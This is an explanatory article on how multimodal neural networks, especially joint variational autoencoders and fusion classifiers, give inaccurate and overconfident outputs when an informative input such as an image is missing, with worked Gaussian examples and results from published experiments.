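# How neural-network inference degrades when informative inputs are missing, and why it matters for reliability

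## What are modalities, encoders and amortised inference?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, or *modality*, such as photographs and text. Developers build such models for hospitals, robots and online shops because one modality often supplies information that another lacks. Sometimes an input is missing in practice. The network still produces an output from the rest, and that output can be both less accurate and more confident than the remaining input warrants.

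Suppose a small model receives a photograph of an animal and a one-word label, "dog". Each input is a modality. It is normal for modalities to carry very unequal amounts of information, as these two do. *A survey of multimodal deep generative models* (Suzuki and Matsuo, 2022) gives the example that a view of the beach conveys more of the concept "ocean" than the sound of waves does, since many different views are consistent with the same sound. Similarly, the photograph shows the dog's breed, colour, posture and background, while the label gives only the species. The photograph is therefore the *informative modality*, meaning that it carries much of what the model needs and the label cannot replace it.

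### Encoders, decoders and the posterior

Many multimodal models assume that each case is generated from a list of numbers, z, called the *latent representation*. For the dog, z might capture breed, posture and lighting, although in a trained network individual numbers seldom correspond to such simple features. A *prior*, p(z), gives the probability of each z before any input is available. A *decoder* is a network that turns z into a distribution over inputs, p(x | z), where x is the photograph and the label together. According to Suzuki and Matsuo, most models of this type also treat the modalities as independent once z is fixed, so the photograph and the label each have their own decoder.

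Using the model usually means working backwards from the inputs x to z. The result is a probability distribution called the *posterior*, p(z | x). Bayes' rule gives it as the prior multiplied by the probability of the inputs given z, divided by the total probability of the inputs, p(x). If the inputs are both the photograph and the label, the posterior is narrow (a brown terrier, lying down). If the only input is the word "dog", the correct posterior is broad and covers every breed and posture in proportion to how common each is. With no input, the posterior is the prior. A sound inference method should produce posteriors that widen in this way as inputs go missing.

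The obstacle is computing p(x), which requires summing over every possible z. Nobody can do that sum exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

### Inference afresh and amortised inference

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling methods, avoids computing p(x) by taking a guided random walk through values of z. The algorithm starts at some z, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it by comparing prior times likelihood at the two points. The comparison doesn't require p(x), which cancels out. After many steps, the values of z along the walk form a sample from the posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) still ranks MCMC as the gold standard for its theoretical guarantees and diagnostics, but the walk has to start again for every new dataset.

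If the photograph is missing, such a sampler can leave its factor out of the product and use only the label's. Suzuki and Matsuo credit deep Boltzmann machines, an older generation of image-and-text models, with handling missing modalities properly. But these models relied on MCMC for training, so they could not directly take in data as complex as raw images.

*Amortised inference* replaces the repeated search with one network trained on many cases. A single *forward pass*, one run of the input through the network's layers, then returns a posterior for any new case. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term for doing computation in advance to make later answers fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, which later work often cites for the term, contrasted reusing earlier computation with "memoryless"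 algorithms, which do as much work on a question the second time as the first. The word comes from accounting, where a firm writes off an asset's cost gradually over its life.

The main reason to use amortised inference is speed. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives a worked example with one unknown quantity. One MCMC run took about a minute, while each neural method took a few dozen milliseconds after a few minutes of training on a laptop. The paper also cites a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own inference. At a minute each, one day's measurements would take a single processor almost two years.

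Amortised inference loses some accuracy. In the same example, the 90% intervals from MCMC contained the true value 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% to 91.3% for the six neural methods. The low figures mean that the intervals were too narrow, and so overconfident, even with no input missing. Part of the error arises because some methods force the posterior into too simple a shape. The rest is the *amortisation gap*, the shortfall of a one-pass answer against a full search for that particular case. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) plotted this gap for one image of a handwritten digit. The network landed near the best answer in one pass, while a step-by-step search took many iterations but ended closer.

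### The variational autoencoder

An *encoder* is a network that maps inputs to a posterior. Suzuki and Matsuo use the word more broadly, for any mapping from inputs to a latent space, including one that returns a single point instead of a distribution. The broader definition is useful because most classifiers and vision-language models have encoders that return a single point. A *joint encoder* takes all the modalities as input and returns a single posterior or representation.

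Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained an encoder and a decoder side by side and named the result the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). In its usual form the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z. The training procedure draws a z from that distribution, passes it to the decoder, and checks how probable the decoder makes the original input. The objective is the *evidence lower bound*, the right-hand side of

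$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left side is the log-probability that the model assigns to a case, which we would like to maximise but cannot compute. The encoder, with weights φ, outputs q(z | x), its approximation to the posterior, and θ denotes the decoder's weights. The first term on the right is the reconstruction term, which is the average log-probability of the true photograph and label when the decoder uses a z sampled from q(z | x). The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's posterior is from the prior. An encoder that always returned the prior, whatever its inputs, would make the second term zero but reconstruct very badly. Training moves the posterior away from the prior only as far as the improvement in reconstruction outweighs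 the increase in divergence.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality equals the divergence between the encoder's posterior and the true one, so raising the bound tends to move the encoder towards the true posterior, but only for inputs that occur in training. If every training case has both a photograph and a label, the objective does not constrain what the encoder returns for a label alone, and joint encoders do fail when their images are missing.

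### How inputs go missing

Inputs go missing mostly for ordinary reasons. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor limitations, cost, privacy and data loss. Its most unusual example is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, whose inclinometer (a tilt sensor) failed under the extreme temperature cycles on Mars. NASA responded with a software patch that changed how the navigation algorithms start up. In medicine, the input often never existed. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast biopsies, which doctors perform only after an abnormal mammogram, so most screening patients have no biopsy for a model to use.

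Inputs can be missing during training or during use. If some of the records used to fit the network are incomplete, developers can see the gaps and have time to drop the records, fill them in or design around them. In use, the finished network has to answer even when a case lacks one of its inputs. A method that works for gaps in training does not necessarily work for gaps in use. Statisticians often use multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and pools the results, but Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) note in *Prediction with Missing Data* that it is generally not an option when a single new patient needs a prediction.

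Missing inputs are hardest to handle when a network was trained only on complete data. This is common because, as Choi and colleagues observe, people who assemble benchmark datasets often discard incomplete samples. For example, a driving dataset may exclude recordings in which a sensor failed, often because of extreme weather or light. A network trained on the remaining recordings then has no training examples from the conditions in which that sensor is most likely to fail.

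### The three missingness mechanisms

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The standard classification grew out of that paper and groups missing data by what the probability that a value is missing depends on.

- *Missing completely at random* (MCAR): it depends on nothing in the data. An upload error destroys one photograph in fifty, whatever the photograph shows.
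- *Missing at random* (MAR): it depends only on what remains observed. Photographs are scarcer for cases with the label "bat", because bats fly at night, but among bats the losses are pure chance. The name misleads many newcomers, since absence here does follow a pattern.
- *Missing not at random* (MNAR): it depends on something unobserved, possibly the missing input itself. Users delete photographs that came out too dark, and nothing in the label reveals which those were.

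The same fault can fall under any of the three mechanisms, depending on its cause. Choi and colleagues consider a vehicle with a video camera and LiDAR, a laser range sensor. If the LiDAR cuts out by chance, the data are MCAR. If it cuts out because of bad weather that the camera can pick up, they are MAR. If the cause is a temperature that no camera records, they are MNAR, and the sampler can no longer safely leave out the missing factor.

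Even MAR can badly distort an evaluation. Choi and colleagues simulated two binary inputs and an outcome determined from them by a logical rule, then removed half of the second input's values, with a probability that depended on the first. They scored each input by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two inputs scored 0.83 and 0.84 on the full data, but 0.66 and 0.93 on the complete cases alone. A developer who looked only at the complete cases would wrongly conclude that the second input was much more useful.

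A missing value can be evidence about the outcome. Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to report any medication, so a blank field raises the probability of injury. A model can therefore predict the probability of injury given only the observed values, or given those values *and* the fact that a field is blank. In cancer care, *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (2025) describes a patient with no tumour genomics because the patient was too frail for a biopsy. Filling in a typical genomic profile would discard the evidence that the patient was frail.

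### What goes in the empty slot

A network with a fixed set of inputs needs some value in every slot. The value that stands in for an absent modality is a *placeholder*, and several kinds are in use:

- zeros, either in place of the raw input or in place of the features computed from it;
- random values, or noise;
- the average of that input over the training data, or its average given the inputs that are present, both of which *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) analyses;
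- a copy from elsewhere, such as the previous frame of a video or the matching input from a similar case;
- a special token or vector that marks the slot as empty, either fixed in advance or learned in training.

None of these placeholders is inherently neutral. An image of zeros is a black photograph, and a network that wasn't trained on empty slots would process it as one. But Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that almost any deterministic placeholder allows optimal prediction under any of the three mechanisms, provided that developers train the network with that placeholder and have enough data. This suggests that the choice of placeholder matters less than whether the network was trained with it, at least when data are plentiful.

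### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

When the photograph is missing, performance drops because some of the information is gone and no method can recover it. The network may also make poor use of the information that is left.

We can state the distinction exactly using *Bayes risk*, which *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) defines as the lowest achievable average error for a given prediction problem. The *unavoidable loss* is the increase in Bayes risk when the photograph is missing. The *avoidable loss* is how far the model's average error without the photograph exceeds this new Bayes risk.

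Suppose the task is to name a dog's breed, there are ten equally common breeds, and the photograph always identifies the right one. Given only the word "dog", the best possible answer is 10% for each breed. The average log loss of that answer (the negative natural logarithm of the probability placed on the true breed) is 2.30, compared with zero for the best answer given the photograph. If the network instead returns 91% for poodle and 1% for each of the others, its average loss is 4.15, which is 1.85 more than necessary. Its top guess is still right one time in ten, as often as any guess from the ideal answer would be. Accuracy alone would therefore miss the avoidable loss, which comes entirely from misplaced confidence.

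Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, prove a matching result for models that cannot be retrained. They define the *Bayes gap* as the difference between the model's prediction and the best prediction from the inputs that remain. For log loss and squared error, a correction computed from those inputs can remove only the error due to this gap. A large drop in performance may therefore leave less error to correct than a small one.

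The Bayes risk is unknown outside toy examples, so researchers need a substitute for it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: a model trained and tested on text and images, the same model tested on text alone, and a separate model trained and tested on text alone. The drop in performance from the first to the second is the *missing-modality gap*, which includes both avoidable and unavoidable loss. The text-only model is the *single-modality baseline*. If it beats the multimodal model on text alone, the difference is avoidable, because both models were tested on the same input. This difference probably underestimates the avoidable loss, since the baseline is also an imperfect network and may not make the best possible use of the text.

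## Why does a single forward pass fail when an informative input is absent?

An encoder trained only on complete cases learns a fixed rule for combining its inputs, with no way to account for a missing one. When the photograph is missing, the network applies the same rule to a placeholder, which influences the result as much as a real photograph would have. The damage depends on the size of that influence. We can see why in a model with a single latent variable, whose posteriors can be calculated by hand.

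### A worked example

Let z be a number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The "image" x is z plus random noise of variance 0.01, and the "text" w is z plus random noise of variance 1, so the image measures z much more precisely than the text does.

With normal distributions, Bayes' rule becomes arithmetic on *precisions*, where a precision is 1 divided by a variance. The image has a precision of 100 and the text has a precision of 1. The prior counts as a third source, with a value of 0 and a precision of 1. The posterior's precision is the total, 102, and its mean is the average of the three values weighted by precision:

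$$p(z\mid x,w)=\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{100x+w}{102},\;\frac{1}{102}\right).$$

Suppose training has produced a joint encoder that returns exactly this distribution for every pair of inputs, so no network could do better on complete data. If the image is missing, the text is w = 2, and a developer puts 0 in the image's slot, the encoder returns a mean of 2/102, or about 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The correct posterior depends only on the prior and the text. Its precision is 2, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation about 0.71.

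The encoder's answer of 0.02 ± 0.10 is therefore far from the correct 1 ± 0.71 and seven times too narrow. Its 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.21, which would contain the true z in only about 8% of such cases. Its log loss is about 72 higher than the correct posterior's. All of that excess is avoidable, and it is far larger than the 1.85 from the overconfident guess about dog breeds.

With the placeholder, the encoder adds 100 × 0 to the numerator and the image's precision of 100 to the denominator, although there is no image. This pulls the mean towards zero and makes the reported uncertainty too small. A different placeholder would change only the mean. If the developer filled the slot with random noise that happened to be −1.3, the encoder would return −1.25 ± 0.10, which is further from the truth but has the same uncertainty.

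Losing the text instead does almost no harm, because the text has a weight of only 1 in 102. If x = 1 and the developer sets w to 0, the encoder returns 0.980 ± 0.099, and the correct answer from the image alone is 0.990 ± 0.100. The failure therefore matters mainly when the missing input is informative. The table below keeps w = 2 and the image at 0, and varies how precise the image would have been. Each row uses the exact encoder for that noise level.

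| Noise variance of the image | Encoder's answer with the image set to 0 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 ± 0.58 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 ± 0.29 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.10 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 ± 0.01 | 1 ± 0.71 |

Replacing an image with a placeholder worsens the answer more when the encoder gains more from having the image. If the image is as noisy as the text, losing it does modest damage.

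### One input, two correct answers

The encoder in this example has not malfunctioned, because 0.02 ± 0.10 would have been the right answer if a real image had given a reading of 0 alongside a text value of 2. Such a pair isn't very unusual, since about one in twenty complete cases with an image reading of 0 has a text value at least 2 away from zero. *VAEs in the Presence of Missing Data* (2020) makes the general point that a VAE's encoder cannot distinguish a missing element from an observed value of zero. A missing image and a real reading of 0 call for different answers, but the encoder receives the same two numbers in both cases and must return the same answer.

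Williams, Nash and Nazábal (2018), in *Autoencoders and Probabilistic Inference with Missing Data*, worked out the exact solution for *factor analysis*, a model in which each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus noise. The precision of the posterior is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_{j} m_j\,\frac{1}{\psi_j}\,v_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Here I is the prior's precision, ψ_j is the noise variance of input j, and v_j holds the weights that connect input j to the latent numbers. The switch m_j is 1 if input j is present and 0 if it is missing. Only inputs that are present add a term, so a missing input has the same effect as one with infinite noise. In the worked example, the formula gives 1 for the prior + 100 for the image + 1 for the text, and a missing image should remove the 100.

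An encoder trained on complete data learns only the case in which every input is present. Williams and colleagues point out that each pattern of missing inputs requires a different linear encoder, and that D inputs can produce 2^D − 1 patterns with at least one input present. An image and a text would need three encoders. A few hundred pixels that can go missing separately would need too many to store.

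They also tested the complete-data encoder with average values in the empty slots, using 1,965 small greyscale video frames of a face. With a quarter of each test frame missing, the mean squared error on the missing pixels was 0.027, compared with 0.014 for exact inference. With half the pixels missing at random, it was 0.020 compared with 0.007. Using the wrong encoder therefore roughly doubled the error in the first case and nearly tripled it in the second, a much milder effect than in the worked example. Neighbouring pixels in a face carry much of the same information, so the remaining pixels could probably substitute for any that were missing. Mean squared error also measures only the accuracy of the estimated values, so it would not show whether the posterior was too narrow.

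### Why sampling from the same model works

The model in the worked example contains everything needed for the right answer. An MCMC sampler would find it without any placeholder, by leaving out the image's factor. The score of a candidate z is then the prior's factor times the text's factor:

$$e^{-z^2/2}\times e^{-(2-z)^2/2}\;\propto\;e^{-(z-1)^2}.$$

This is a normal curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2, which is exactly the correct posterior.

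A trained encoder has no separate factor to leave out when an input is missing, because its weights already combine all the sources. Amortised inference is fast because training does this combining in advance, but it does so for one particular set of inputs. Suzuki and Matsuo likewise argue that joint VAEs, unlike the older sampling-based models, cannot deal with missing modalities because they perform inference by forward propagation.

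### How this differs from the amortisation gap

A natural first guess is that the encoder is just inaccurate, as all amortised inference is to some degree. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, gave the standard account of that inaccuracy. Let B be the evidence lower bound for one case with the distribution that the encoder returns, and let B* be the bound with the best distribution of the permitted shape. The total shortfall from log p(x) is then the sum of two gaps:

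$$\text{approximation gap}=\log p(x)-B^{*},\qquad \text{amortisation gap}=B^{*}-B.$$

The *approximation gap* arises because the approximate posterior is restricted to a shape, usually a normal distribution with independent components, that cannot match the true posterior. The *amortisation gap* is how much worse the approximation is when the network produces it in one pass instead of through a full search.

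Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in *nats*, units based on the natural logarithm. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortisation gap was 1.34, which a larger encoder reduced to 1.11. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of objects, the amortisation gap was 37.47 nats.

In the worked example, both gaps are zero on complete data, because the true posterior is a normal distribution and the encoder can output any normal distribution and always outputs the right one. A larger encoder, or more training on complete cases, would therefore change nothing. The formula for the amortisation gap can also be applied to the case with the placeholder, but the term would then cover two different faults. The ordinary gap is error on the kind of case the network was trained on. When the image is missing,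 the network still applies the mapping it learned from complete cases without error, but that mapping does not give the posterior for the inputs that remain.

Training also affects the two faults differently. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder partly adapts to the encoder's approximations, so the pair can work better together than the encoder's accuracy alone would suggest. The decoder cannot adapt in this way to an error that appears only after training, when the model is in use.

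It might seem that the cure is to train an encoder that never receives the image. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, showed that this can produce a third fault, the *conditioning gap*. It arises if the encoder receives only some of the inputs but the objective still rewards reconstruction of all of them. Every case with the same text must then share one posterior, whatever its image shows. Write C for the inputs that the encoder receives and C̄ for those it does not. The shared posterior that scores best is

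$$\omega(z)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar C\mid C}\big[\log p(z\mid C,\bar C)\big]\Big).$$

The correct posterior is an average of the posteriors for all the images that the text allows. Because the logarithm is inside the expectation, this formula gives a product of them instead. A product assigns low probability to any z that even one plausible image would rule out, so it concentrates on a narrow range of compromise values. In the worked example, the formula gives a mean of w/2 and a variance of 1/102. For w = 2 that is 1 ± 0.10, which has the right centre but is still seven times too narrow.

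The conditioning gap can remain even when the approximation and amortisation gaps are zero. It is present whenever the hidden input carries information about z that the other inputs don't. Bayer and colleagues studied it in sequence models, where designers often hide future observations from the encoder. Their models of traffic flow, handwritten digits and aerial vehicle flight improved when the encoder received all the observations. So if the image is removed from the encoder, the training objective also has to suit an encoder that lacks it.

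### Placeholders outside the training data

The worked example understates the problem by using a linear encoder, whose output is as orderly at x = 0 as at any other input. A real encoder is a nonlinear network, and training constrains its behaviour only near its training inputs.

In MNIST, for instance, background pixels have the value zero, so an image of zeros is a blank page. Every training image contains a digit, so the encoder's output for a blank page is arbitrary and may lie in a region of z that no real image occupied. In that case the decoder, which was trained only on values of z from complete cases, also receives an unfamiliar input. The worked example includes neither problem, so it probably understates what can go wrong in practice.

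### What happened on handwritten digits

Suzuki, Nakayama and Matsuo (2016) tested a VAE with one joint encoder and a separate decoder for each modality in *Joint Multimodal Learning with Deep Generative Models*. Their papers call this plain model JMVAE. The 2022 survey by Suzuki and Matsuo uses the clearer name "joint VAE" and keeps "JMVAE" for a repaired version.

In one experiment, a joint VAE with 64 latent variables was trained on 50,000 complete pairs of MNIST images and digit labels, treated as two modalities. An image has 784 pixels, and a label is one of ten digits. The model's probability for each test image given its label was then estimated in two ways. The encoder received both the image and the label for the first estimate, and the label with an image of zeros for the second. In both cases, the decoder had to account for the true image.

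The joint VAE's lower bound on the log-probability was −84.64 with both inputs and −4838 with the image zeroed. A model that gave every pixel an even chance of being black or white would score 784 × log(0.5), or −543, so the VAE with a zeroed image scored about nine times worse than uniform guessing. The decoder, given a misplaced z, probably assigned very low probability to the actual pixel values, since a lack of information alone would not produce a score that low.

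The two figures are bounds on the same quantity, and Suzuki and colleagues prove that they would converge with unlimited samples of z. Both use the same prior and decoders. The difference of about 4,750 nats therefore comes entirely from where the encoder places its samples.

Some of that difference was unavoidable with a limited number of samples. In the first estimate, the encoder receives the image that the decoder must account for. Given only the label "7", even an ideal encoder would have to spread its samples over every way of writing a seven. But this explains little of the drop. JMVAE-kl, a remedy that trains a separate encoder for labels alone, scored between −129.6 and −112.7. Therefore, at most about 45 nats of the loss were unavoidable for a label-only encoder.

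The full drop is more than 3,000 times the ordinary amortisation gap of 1.34 nats on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because Cremer and colleagues used a different bound and measured the gap on training images, but these differences could not explain a factor that large.

When the label was zeroed, by contrast, the bound on the log-probability of the image was −86.89, slightly better than the −86.91 of an ordinary VAE trained on images alone. Measured against that baseline, losing the label caused no avoidable loss.

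### The latent codes collapse

In *Improving Bi-directional Generation between Different Modalities with Variational Autoencoders*, Suzuki, Nakayama and Matsuo (2018) trained joint VAEs with a two-dimensional latent variable z, so that each sample could be plotted as a point. The points formed a separate group for each of the ten digits when the image and label were both present, but they all fell into one small area when the image was missing, whatever the label.

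The worked example predicts this shrinkage. As the text varies from −2 to 2, the correct mean of z varies from −1 to 1. The encoder with a zeroed image returns means from −0.02 to 0.02, a range 51 times smaller. The label still affects the mean, but the zeroed image outweighs it so heavily that every label produces almost the same mean.

The result also shows that the network did not revert to its prior. The prior is broad, so samples from it would have been scattered widely across the plot. The encoder would produce a small cluster like this one if it were given a particular image, and the placeholder is roughly equivalent to such an image.

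Suzuki and colleagues then compared generation in both directions on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses" or "moustache". On MNIST, the comparison models included two conditional VAEs, CVAE and CMMA, which they trained separately for each direction. The scores are average log-probabilities of the true output, so higher is better. They were estimated differently from the scores in the 2016 paper, so the two sets are not comparable.

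| Task | Joint VAE | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label to image | −977.2 | CVAE −448.8, CMMA −451.1 |
| MNIST, image to label | −0.236 | CVAE −5.293, CMMA −0.297 |
| CelebA, attributes to image | −48,763 | JMVAE-kl −6,852 |
| CelebA, image to attributes | −43.97 | JMVAE-kl −44.13 |

The joint VAE scored better than every model in the comparison column when the small modality was missing, but far worse than all of them when the image was missing. The same weights produced both results, so the failure depends on which input is missing, not on poor training overall.

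### Resampling the missing image did not help

The joint VAE's scores in that table already include an attempted repair. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, had proposed a way to fill in missing pixels with an ordinary VAE:

1. Fill the missing pixels with random values.
2. Run the encoder on the result and draw a sample of z.
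3. Run the decoder on that z and use its output to replace the missing pixels.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat.

Each round should produce a more plausible image, which should lead to a better z. Later authors call the procedure *pseudo-Gibbs* sampling, after Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that updates one group of unknowns at a time. If the encoder returns the exact posterior for complete inputs, pseudo-Gibbs sampling is the same as Gibbs sampling and eventually draws from the correct distribution.

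Rezende and colleagues reported very good completions of digits, faces and house numbers when 60% or 80% of the pixels were missing at random or a square region was removed. The encoder still had part of every image to work from, whereas in the joint VAE experiments the whole image was missing and only the label remained.

On MNIST, Suzuki and colleagues ran 10 rounds. The first image was a blur, and later images were somewhat clearer but did not show the digit specified by the label. The score rose with more rounds but stayed far below that of JMVAE-kl. On CelebA, the faces deteriorated over 40 rounds. They suggest that the problem worsens as the difference in information between the two modalities grows.

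Part of the explanation is that resampling is slow precisely when the missing input is informative. In the worked example, the encoder is exact, so the procedure must eventually reach the right answer. But each round weights the current made-up image by 100 and the text by 1, so the average z moves only 2% of the remaining distance. Starting from a zeroed image and w = 2, the answer is 0.18 ± 0.40 after 10 rounds, 0.55 ± 0.63 after 40, and 0.95 ± 0.71 after about 150. Reaching the same average would take about 15,000 rounds if the image's noise variance were 0.0001, and three if the image were as noisy as the text.

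Simkus and Gutmann (2023), in *Conditional Sampling of Variational Autoencoders via Iterated Approximate Ancestral Sampling*, describe the same trap in trained VAEs. A typical decoder predicts each pixel independently given z, so its predictions must be nearly deterministic to avoid random wrong pixels. This means z almost determines the image. The encoder's posterior is also narrow, so the image almost determines z, and each round ends close to where it began.

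In one example, only the top half of a picture is visible, and the digit could be an 8 or a 9. If the current guess is a 9, the encoder proposes values of z that decode to a 9, and the procedure may never try an 8. In a small synthetic VAE, 50,000 rounds were not enough to find alternatives that lay far apart in the latent space.

*Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Mattei and Frellsen, 2018) corrects for an inexact encoder by adding a check that accepts or rejects each proposed z. The check adds almost no computation, and with it the procedure filled in missing data consistently better than the original on several datasets. But the sampler can still get trapped, and Simkus and Gutmann show that the check can make this worse, because it tends to reject any z that doesn't match the current made-up image. Their own sampler evaluates each proposal using only the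 observed inputs, as an MCMC sampler does when it leaves out the missing factor.

The faces probably got worse because the encoder had trained only on real faces, but resampling requires it to process noise and then the decoder's bad output. If the encoder infers the wrong z for a distorted face, the decoder can produce a more distorted one. Slow convergence cannot explain the decline, since in the worked example every extra round brings the average closer to the right answer.

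Rezende and colleagues prove that if the encoder is accurate enough and the missing pixels already follow the correct distribution, one more round of the method will hardly disturb them. The bound does not guarantee that an inexact encoder will reach that distribution when the missing pixels start as random noise.

### Limits of the evidence

The direct evidence for the collapse comes from only one research group, whose members also wrote the survey that describes the effect, and covers only two datasets of small images. The MNIST models were plain networks with a few layers of 512 units, and the CelebA models used four convolutional layers, which is tiny by current standards. The tables give single figures with no error bars. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain differences as large as that between −84.64 and −4838, but the exact sizes may not carry over to other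 models.

All the joint VAEs were trained only on complete pairs. This makes them a clean test of the mechanism, but they can't show how a network would behave if it had also been trained on incomplete pairs.

Both datasets also pair a large image with a short list of labels. The image is both more informative than the labels and much higher-dimensional, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of these two properties. The failure also occurs in the worked example, where each input is a single number, so it does not require high-dimensional inputs, though Suzuki and colleagues often describe the problem in those terms. Finding out whether dimension makes the failure worse in real networks would require a test with a large but uninformative input, and neither paper includes one.

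## How much do fusion networks lose, and where in the network does the loss arise?

Networks that classify from text and images also do worse when the image is missing, although the loss is usually much milder than in the joint VAEs and sometimes too small to measure. Most of them are *fusion networks*, which merge features from a text encoder and an image encoder before a final layer gives the answer. The main designs differ in how they merge the features:

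- *Concatenation* joins the two lists of features end to end and passes them through a small network.
- *Gated fusion* also learns weights that set how much each feature counts in a given case.
- *Cross-attention* lets the features of each modality draw on the most relevant features of the other.
- *Two-tower models*, such as those built on CLIP, keep the two encoders separate and combine their outputs only at the end.

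### Three ways to train and test

Sui and colleagues trained nine architectures on each of three yes-or-no tasks, for 27 settings in total. Six were fusion networks, which used the first three designs above, each with a smaller and a larger pair of encoders. Two were two-tower models, and one was BLIP-2, a vision-language model, with a classifier attached. The tasks were Hateful Memes (deciding whether a meme is hateful), SNLI-VE (deciding whether a sentence is true or false of a picture) and IU-XRay, which pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports.

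In each setting they compared the multimodal model, with and without its image, with a text-only model, which had the same architecture but received an empty image input in training as well as in testing. The scores are F1, which combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. Four of the 27 settings show the range:

| Setting | Both inputs | Text-only model | Multimodal model without its image |
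|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| IU-XRay, concatenation | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention, larger encoders | 66.93 | 66.93 | 66.85 |

The missing-modality gap averaged 4.74 points, with a median of 3.45 and a range of 0.08 to 20.29. Five of the 27 settings account for more than half of the total loss. In every setting, the multimodal model without its image scored below the text-only model, by an average of 3.31 points, so using the text-only model instead would have avoided about 70% of the average loss. The text-only model scored below the multimodal model with both inputs in 26 settings and tied with it in the other.

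Losses of similar size can have very different causes. On SNLI-VE, the cross-attention network lost 20.29 points without its image and 22.16 without its text. A text-only model scored 15.50 points higher than the network did without its image, so most of that loss was avoidable. An image-only model scored only 4.26 points higher than the network did without its text, so most of that loss was probably due to the missing information.

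SNLI-VE may exaggerate the avoidable part of the loss, because the wording of its sentences often hints at the answer. Training on text alone pushes a model to learn these hints more than training with pictures does. But Sui and colleagues found the same ordering on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures that they added partly to check this. Accuracy was 50.8% with both inputs, 47.2% for a text-only model and 38.9% for the multimodal model without its image. When they gave the multimodal model pictures from the wrong questions, it scored 39.9%, about the same as with no picture. This fits the Gaussian example, in which the encoder processes a placeholder as if it were a real image with misleading content.

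### Where the gap is negligible

Seven of the 27 gaps were below one point, and six of those were on Hateful Memes. One reason is that images helped very little there. With both inputs, every architecture except BLIP-2 scored less than half a point above its text-only version. Memes usually have their text printed on the picture, so the two inputs overlap. The models may also have had little skill to lose. On a test set split evenly between the two classes, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7, and all nine models scored between 66.9 and 69.5 with both inputs.

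A network can lose much more performance when images are missing than it gained from using them. The smaller cross-attention network gained 0.41 points from images on Hateful Memes and lost 11.19 without them. On SNLI-VE, a two-tower model gained 0.04 points and lost 5.28. In the Gaussian example, the loss grew with the image's usefulness because the encoder weighted each input exactly as much as its usefulness justified. Trained networks can evidently rely on an image far more than that.

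Sui and colleagues suggest that fusion designs with more explicit interaction between modalities tend to lose more. With the smaller encoders, cross-attention had the largest average gap, 12.0 points, compared with 6.5 for concatenation and 5.8 for gating. With the larger encoders, though, the average gaps were 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5 points, so the design made almost no difference.

In 11 of the 27 settings, the shortfall against the text-only model was under one percentage point, which is about four of the 366 cases in the IU-XRay test set. The consistent direction across settings is better evidence than any single difference this small.

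### Rotated weights

Sui and colleagues compared the weights of each multimodal model with those of its text-only version to find out what multimodal training had changed. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and its output depends much more on some directions of the input than on others. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, ranks these directions. The top few span a *subspace*, the equivalent of a plane in three-dimensional space.

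*Principal angles* measure how far one subspace is tilted from another. At 0° the two layers respond mainly to the same features of their input, and at 90° their main features have nothing in common. If the columns of V_TI and V_T hold the top directions for the multimodal and text-only models, the angles are

$$\theta_i=\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(V_{TI}^{\top}V_{T}\right),$$

where σ_i is the i-th singular value of the product. In the cross-attention network on SNLI-VE, the average angle was 16° in one of the attention layers and 2° in the final classifier.

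Across the 27 settings, the average angle in the layers where the modalities interact correlated with the missing-modality gap at 0.91, after rescaling within each architecture family. Without rescaling, the correlations within the three larger families ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

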